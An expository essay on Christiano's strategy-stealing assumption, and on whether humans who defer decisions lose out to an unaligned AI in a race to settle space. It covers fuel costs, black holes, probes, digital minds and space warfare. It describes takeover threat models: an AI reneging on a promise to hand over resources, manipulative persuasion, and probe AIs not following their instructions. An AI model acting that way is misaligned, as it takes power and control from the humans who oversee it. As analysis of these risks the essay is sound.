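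The speed of light limits how much fuel ships can usefully burn in a race. On a journey of a billion light-years, a ship at 99% of light speed arrives about ten million years after a beam of light that left with it. A one-ton ship with a kinetic energy of about 1,000 times its own mass-energy would arrive only 500 years after the light. Reaching that energy would take about 140,000 tons of hydrogen with perfect engines, and extra fuel could save at most those 500 years. Gas and dust would hit such a ship extremely hard, though, so racers would probably put more resources into shielding and spare ships than into speed. Carlsmith's "locust-like" agents, which burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster, would therefore need either very heavy ships or a very dangerous route.

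### Matter dropped into black holes

Owners who feed matter to a black hole for energy lose it for good as building material. If Hawking was right about black hole radiation, they could eventually recover the energy that went in with it by letting the hole evaporate. For a hole of mass *M*, the standard estimate of the time is

*t* ≈ 5120π*G*²*M*³/(*ħc*⁴).

A black hole with the mass of the Sun would take about 2 × 10⁶⁷ years to evaporate. The time grows with the cube of the mass, so the black hole at the center of the Milky Way, which is about four million times as massive as the Sun, would take around 10⁸⁷ years. Large black holes will not start to shrink until the background radiation is colder than they are. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that this will take 520 billion years for a black hole of a billion solar masses.

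Collecting the energy would be hard even for an extremely patient civilization. The physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out that solid matter flows like a liquid over about 10⁶⁵ years, so the civilization would have to keep rebuilding its equipment. Protons may also decay long before then.

Sandberg and colleagues mention that black holes could also be used to absorb waste heat. A hole of a billion solar masses has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ kelvin. In principle, a civilization that released its heat into one could erase a bit today using a tiny fraction of the energy it would need if it radiated the heat into space, without waiting for the universe to cool. But a machine cold enough to benefit fully would radiate almost no heat, so it would work extremely slowly.

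Some matter falls into black holes naturally. According to Sandberg and colleagues, about 2.5% of the matter that goes into stars ends up in black holes that form when massive stars die. They use a rate of about one solar mass of new stars per year for a galaxy, which implies a loss of some 25 solar masses in 1,000 years, a negligible amount in a galaxy of more than 100 billion stars. A civilization that planned to wait for billions of years could reduce the loss by adding dust to gas clouds, which would make them break up into smaller stars.

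### Spending under competition

Owners use negligible energy before choosing their ends if they wait about a thousand years, live mainly on starlight and send out small probes. The amount becomes large if their energy use keeps growing much beyond that, if they move heavy masses at high speed, or if they feed much of their matter to black holes. They can avoid all three if they have no rivals, but may not be able to otherwise.

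Suppose two groups race to claim stars, and each burns 90% of the usable fuel at every star to reach the next one. If humans started with 99% of the resources and copied their rival perfectly, they would still hold 99% of what was left. The copying would have worked by Christiano's standard, but humans would have only a tenth of the fuel they could have had without the race. The rival might not mind if it wanted to spread as fast as possible, because the burned fuel would have served that purpose. This is a more serious version of Dai's objection, and the promise to stop after 1,000 years answers it only if the rival stops too.

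Humans could also lose influence over the future by spending resources on themselves. Christiano imagines an unaligned AI that has 1% of resources and uses all of them to influence the future, while humans use only a tenth of theirs for this. The AI might then end up with about 10% of the influence. The energy humans use for homes and holidays might be trivial compared with the Sun's output, but it could still determine who builds the most factories while industry is small and growing quickly. Christiano expects this to be a one-time advantage and suggests a majority could recover some of it by taxing savers.

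He also notes that a large majority doesn't have to copy a minority's destructive strategy, because it can stop the minority from carrying it out. In a race through space, it would have to act early. In another 1998 email, Hanson wrote that the cost of catching colonists who slip ahead of the wave grows roughly exponentially with their lead. Hanson (2008) argued that whether our descendants strip their surroundings or use them sparingly depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. An agreement to save fuel would be far easier to enforce before the first fast ships leave than after.

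## From convertible matter to preserved influence

Suppose the owners reach technological maturity with most of their free energy left, and their machines can turn steel wire into almost anything quickly and efficiently. They could still end up with less influence than they expected, because a rival gained on them while they were undecided or because the matter is no longer theirs.

### Shares and totals

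A loss can reduce how much people have without reducing their share. In Christiano's example, humans start with 99 units of resources and an unaligned AI with 1. If both have to rebuild everything they own and lose 10% in the process, humans keep 89.1 units and the AI keeps 0.9, so humans still have 99% of what remains.

The result is different if only humans incur the loss. An agent that knows from the start what it wants can build the final product at once, while undecided people have to build something provisional and remake it later. The figures below are illustrative, and neither Christiano nor Taylor calculated them.

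| Loss in reconversion | Who bears it | Humans keep | AI keeps | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Both | 89.1 | 0.9 | 99% |
| 10% | Only humans | 89.1 | 1 | 98.9% |
| 90% | Both | 9.9 | 0.1 | 99% |
| 90% | Only humans | 9.9 | 1 | 90.8% |

If humans lose 10% of their units and the other side loses nothing, their share of the total falls by only about a tenth of a percentage point, but they have lost 9.9 units. If they lose 90%, or 89.1 units, they still own more than nine tenths of what is left. Their share stays this high only because they started so far ahead. If each side had started with 50 units, a 10% loss would leave humans with 47% of the total, and a 90% loss would leave them with 9%.

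The share matters most during a contest, when each side's factories and defenses have to match the other's. Afterward, someone who wants to build hospitals cares about the total. Taylor's theorem guarantees only a share, so a majority can keep 99% of the stock and still have less as the stock shrinks.

Repeated losses are more dangerous than a single one. Suppose humans keep changing their minds and lose 10% of their holdings each time, while the AI loses nothing. After 44 rounds, the humans would have slightly less than the AI. People who rebuild once, after the contest, avoid these repeated losses.

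A rival with fixed goals may also have to rebuild more than it seems. A paperclip maximizer needs solar collectors, ships and weapons to win a race, and must then turn them into paperclips. It avoids this conversion only where the same object is useful both during the race and afterwards. It can look for such overlaps, for instance by making the frames of its collectors out of wire, while people who haven't decided what they ultimately want don't know which overlaps to look for. Humans are therefore at a disadvantage only to the extent that their reconversion takes more resources than the rival's.

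If the owners have a star's worth of hydrogen, rebuilding ordinary materials takes far less than 10% of their energy supply. A 90% loss would need a cause other than thermodynamics, such as a race that burned most of their fuel.

### Postponing the final use

Carl Shulman, who has worked with Bostrom on the ethics of advanced AI, made the best argument that owners can stay undecided and lose almost nothing. In 2012, he compared two civilizations that start to settle an empty universe at about the same time. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the "Locusts" want only to spread as fast as possible. He argued that the Eudaimonians could spread almost exactly as fast, because they could put off creating the happy lives until they had reached the most distant galaxies.

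A probe that can build copies of itself already has to carry an AI, star charts and an enormous library of engineering knowledge. Instructions about what to do after the race might add a billionth to the data, and data is only part of the probe's mass. Shulman suggested the added instructions might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind, which a ship near the speed of light covers in less than four days. Luck would matter far more, since a single collision with a meteorite could delay a probe for longer.

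In an infinite universe, even such a tiny handicap would eventually let the Locusts surround their rivals. But cosmic expansion limits how far anyone can travel, so the race ends before the handicap matters. As the last unclaimed galaxies fill up, the Eudaimonians also have less reason to burn resources for speed and can start saving them.

The argument applies particularly well to undecided owners because they don't have to give the probe a final goal. They could instruct it to wait for further orders.

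*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, an essay about which values would do best in a race to settle space, calls this kind of reasoning the "convergent preemptive colonization argument". It considers this a good reason to expect many different values to survive such a race, but describes Shulman's version as "far from unassailable". The argument's strength depends heavily on which values are competing.

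Postponement works for the Eudaimonians because nothing they do during the race conflicts with what they want afterwards. Other values may conflict with some of the steps. One commenter on the essay imagined that a civilization could reach full technological maturity only by covering half its planets with computer chips. A civilization that considered this terrible would refuse, and less scrupulous rivals would overtake it. The commenter's more realistic example was a technology that requires "suffering subroutines", parts of a computer program that can suffer. People who used this technology during the race would cause suffering, even if they planned to care about it afterwards.

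This is a bigger problem for undecided people than for the Eudaimonians, who at least know what they want to avoid. Undecided people may do something to get ahead and only later learn that they object to it. If there are many routes to mature technology, they can avoid the most doubtful ones and lose little time, but nobody knows how many routes there are.

### Matter beyond the reach of those who decide

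Shulman's plan leaves most of the resources extremely far from the people who are supposed to decide how to use them. Sending the decision to the ships isn't the main difficulty. If a ship leaves at 99% of the speed of light and people send their decision 1,000 years later, the message catches up after about 100,000 years. It would therefore reach a ship bound for the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, long before the ship arrived.

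But the senders can't enforce their instructions once the ship has left. If something went wrong in Andromeda, the news would take 2.5 million years to reach them, and any help they sent would take slightly longer to arrive. No news would ever come back from the farther part of the region that ships can reach. The atoms there might be perfectly convertible, but whether they were converted as instructed would depend entirely on the machines the senders had launched.

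One reply is that machines can keep instructions intact far better than living things can keep their genes. Suppose a probe stores three copies of a file, and each bit in each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. If the probe takes a majority vote, it gets a given bit wrong only about three times in a trillion. If it does this regularly and repairs the damaged copies, errors don't accumulate.

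Owners who can run copies of the people or institutions making the decision could also send those copies with the ships. The copies could then examine local conditions and choose without waiting for orders. They might come to disagree with one another or with the people at home, which would be acceptable to owners who want each place to make its own choice but not to owners who want one coordinated project.

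Both replies assume that the AI in charge of the probe wants to follow its instructions. Error correction preserves a flawed AI as faithfully as a good one. Owners can reduce this risk by testing their designs before launch, but a race may force them to launch before they have done so.

### Matter that houses minds

By the time the owners decide what to do with the matter, digital minds may already be running on it. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers computer programs with conscious experiences and desires, whose interests could matter morally in their own right. Such minds could multiply very quickly, since software is easy to copy wherever there is spare hardware. If a million digital minds doubled in number every year, there would be 16 billion after 14 years, about twice the present human population.

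If a rival or a careless company had filled a solar system with computers that ran these minds, dismantling the computers could kill the minds. Converting the computers would take the same energy as converting any other machines, but their owners would have strong moral reasons not to do it.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that an owner can delete a digital mind and immediately replace it with a fully developed newer one on the same hardware. This is the most efficient kind of reconversion, since no matter has to be moved, but it might be among the worst morally. Economic pressure could make it very common whenever the newer mind was more productive, which could result in enormous numbers of short lives. Shulman and Bostrom think that minds which could live for a long time but usually die young may have an especially strong claim to resources for extending their lives.

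Digital minds could also have strong claims to resources because they get more out of them. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. If the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life. A simple utilitarian would then give everything to the digital minds once humans were no longer useful to them. Many other moral views reject this conclusion, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that even widely accepted principles lead to difficulties. If digital minds had an equal right to a basic income, for example, their growing numbers could push the payment below what a human needs to survive. If they had equal votes, they could soon outvote humans on every question, including how to use the resources humans had been saving.

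Convertibility provides part of an answer. A mind that runs as software needs a computer, but not necessarily the one it is running on, so the owners could build it another and then dismantle the first. (Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or the same one.) The owners would still have to set aside enough matter and energy for all the minds, but they could choose which matter to use.

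Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. They compare it with giving everything to one group or the other. For a utilitarian, the compromise is about 99.99% as good as giving everything to super-beneficiaries. From an ordinary human point of view, it may be more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because the total would be so large. For example, 0.01% of the Sun's output is about two billion times as much power as humanity uses today.

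This also affects how much a reconversion loss matters. Losing 10% of the resources hardly matters to someone who would be almost as happy with 0.01% of them as with all of them, but a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible would lose about 10% of the value.

The harder part is making the compromise last when one side outnumbers the other. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that live well and want to preserve the arrangement. They recognize that it may be wrong to design someone's preferences to secure their consent, and that many people would object to parents who used genetic engineering to do this to their children. But a programmer has no natural default and must give a new mind some preferences. It might also be possible to design a mind whose respect for humans doesn't conflict with its other desires.

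They also think some restrictions on copying could be fair. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, societies would probably limit how many they made. A government might require anyone who copied a mind to set aside enough money to support the copy, or to share their vote with it. Such rules would be much easier to introduce before copying began, so people who want to keep their options open have a reason to be careful about which minds they create in the meantime.

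### Matter whose controller refuses

A solar system of ideal feedstock is of no use to people if a rival controls it. That rival might be an unaligned AI, a government, a company, or an AI that promised to hand over the resources and then didn't. Christiano's idea of flexible influence already includes control, but the convertibility claim is only about matter, so anyone who uses that claim to defend his idea has to argue separately that people would keep control of the resources.

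Convertibility can even make it harder to keep control of resources. A paperclip maximizer with crude tools has little use for a library, but with mature technology it could turn the shelves and the building into paperclips. Bostrom's reason for expecting an advanced agent to want an asteroid also applies to its neighbors' property.

Trade is one possible reply. If humans own something the controller wants, they may be able to use it to buy back what they need. An agent that only wants to maximize the number of paperclips would sell one ton of steel for two. But trade only works if humans still hold something of value that the controller can't simply take.

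Humans could also try to take the resources by force, which might be very hard at great distances. *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) points out that an invading ship has to slow down when it arrives. Launchers at home can accelerate the ship, but it can't count on similar equipment at its destination, so it has to carry fuel for braking, which the launchers also have to accelerate.

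The fuel needed for braking grows exponentially with speed. If a ship brakes with an ideal rocket that fuses hydrogen into helium, about 100 tons must be launched to bring one ton to rest from half the speed of light, and about 10,000 tons from 80% of light speed. On the longest journeys, cosmic expansion would do some of the braking. A rocket that could turn its fuel entirely into light would need a launch mass of only three tons to stop one ton from 80% of light speed, but even a mature civilization may be unable to build one. The defenders, meanwhile, can use all the matter and energy in their own galaxy.

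If defenders do have such an advantage, whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. This would help humans who settle galaxies with AI they can trust, because a rival would find it hard to take the galaxies while humans decided what to do with them. The same advantage would protect an unaligned AI that arrived first, which would be just as bad for humans.

But a missile doesn't have to slow down. An attacker who couldn't capture a structure might still destroy it, or threaten to. Very large structures such as solar collectors would be easy to find and might be unable to dodge. The owners could spread their equipment out and keep some of it moving, but this could make it less efficient.

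### Ends that need a particular thing

The owners might also come to want something that no quantity of atoms can provide, such as the survival of the Amazon's species, the original manuscript of a book, or a friend who died during the wait. Mature technology could perhaps build a perfect copy of the manuscript from a good enough scan, but the copy would not be the paper the author wrote on.

The natural reply is to leave such things alone. Everything people have built weighs about a trillion tons, or roughly one five-billionth of Earth's mass, and Earth has about three millionths of the Sun's mass. Owners who left the planet untouched would therefore give up almost none of the solar system's resources. They could also make detailed records of anything they couldn't protect.

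This works if the owners can protect Earth during the contest and if everything they will care about is on it. The first condition could fail if a rival builds on its own territory without restraint, because humans would have to match it with whatever is close at hand, and early in a race most of that is on Earth. The second could also fail, since a lifeless moon might seem like good raw material until somebody discovered that its craters held a unique record of the early solar system. Waiting gives people time to discover what matters to them, but that helps only if those things still exist.

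Some ends depend on what other people do with their own matter. Suppose humans conclude that nobody should ever create a mind that suffers terribly. Owning 99% of the resources wouldn't ensure this, because an owner with the other 1% could create an enormous number of such minds. Humans would need an agreement, or the power to enforce a ban. Shulman and Bostrom think an agreement is a realistic hope, since humans can flourish without extremely bad lives and many moral views give great weight to preventing them. Humans might be willing to give up some of their resources in exchange for such a ban.

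### Christiano's verdict and the eleven failures

Christiano was willing to rely on the strategy-stealing assumption but conceded that it "isn't really true". He listed eleven ways it could fail, none of which is mainly about the difficulty of turning one kind of matter into another. Convertibility would help with only two of them, and only slightly.

Humans are fragile because they need food, air and a narrow range of temperatures, so an AI can threaten them in ways they can't threaten it. Human owners who could quickly turn spare matter into shelters and medicine would be safer, but an attacker could use the same technology to make weapons.

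Humans spend part of their wealth on enjoying life now, while an AI can put everything into growth. With highly convertible matter, people could live in comfortable houses and turn them into factories if a rival became dangerous. They would lose less by enjoying their wealth, but they couldn't recover the energy they had used or the growth they had missed.

Three of the remaining failures concern getting others to act on one's behalf. It may be easier to train AI to pursue a simple goal that people can check, such as making money, than to train it to preserve human control. AI systems may later face the same problem when they design their successors, so their values could drift. Human institutions also tend to work better when their goals are easy to measure. In each case, humans could own excellent raw material but have nobody they could rely on to use it for them.

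Persuasion creates two more problems. Humans may be unable to talk to others safely when a powerful AI is trying to manipulate them, but if they cut themselves off, they lose contact with the world they are supposed to be influencing. Some values may also be easier to argue for than others, which would give their supporters an advantage unrelated to physical resources.

Christiano's worries about bargaining, recklessness and unity arise from how groups interact. An agent that doesn't mind widespread destruction can credibly threaten it, but humans can't, because they would hate to carry out the threat. A group with 1% of the resources may take risks that endanger everyone, since most of what it risks belongs to others. Agents with one simple, shared goal may cooperate more easily than humans, who disagree about what they want. Taylor's theorem avoids the first two problems by assuming that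 the players always divide the same total.

The ninth failure is more speculative. If many civilizations like ours exist inside computer simulations, some of our influence may depend on how those simulations turn out, and an unaligned AI might be better able to affect the outcome.

These failures can reduce the human share much more than losses from reconversion do. In the earlier example, humans still had 98.9% of what remained after they alone lost 10% in reconversion. If a persuasive AI instead convinced the owners of 50 of the 99 human units to hand them over, the human share would fall to 49%, even though every unit would be intact.
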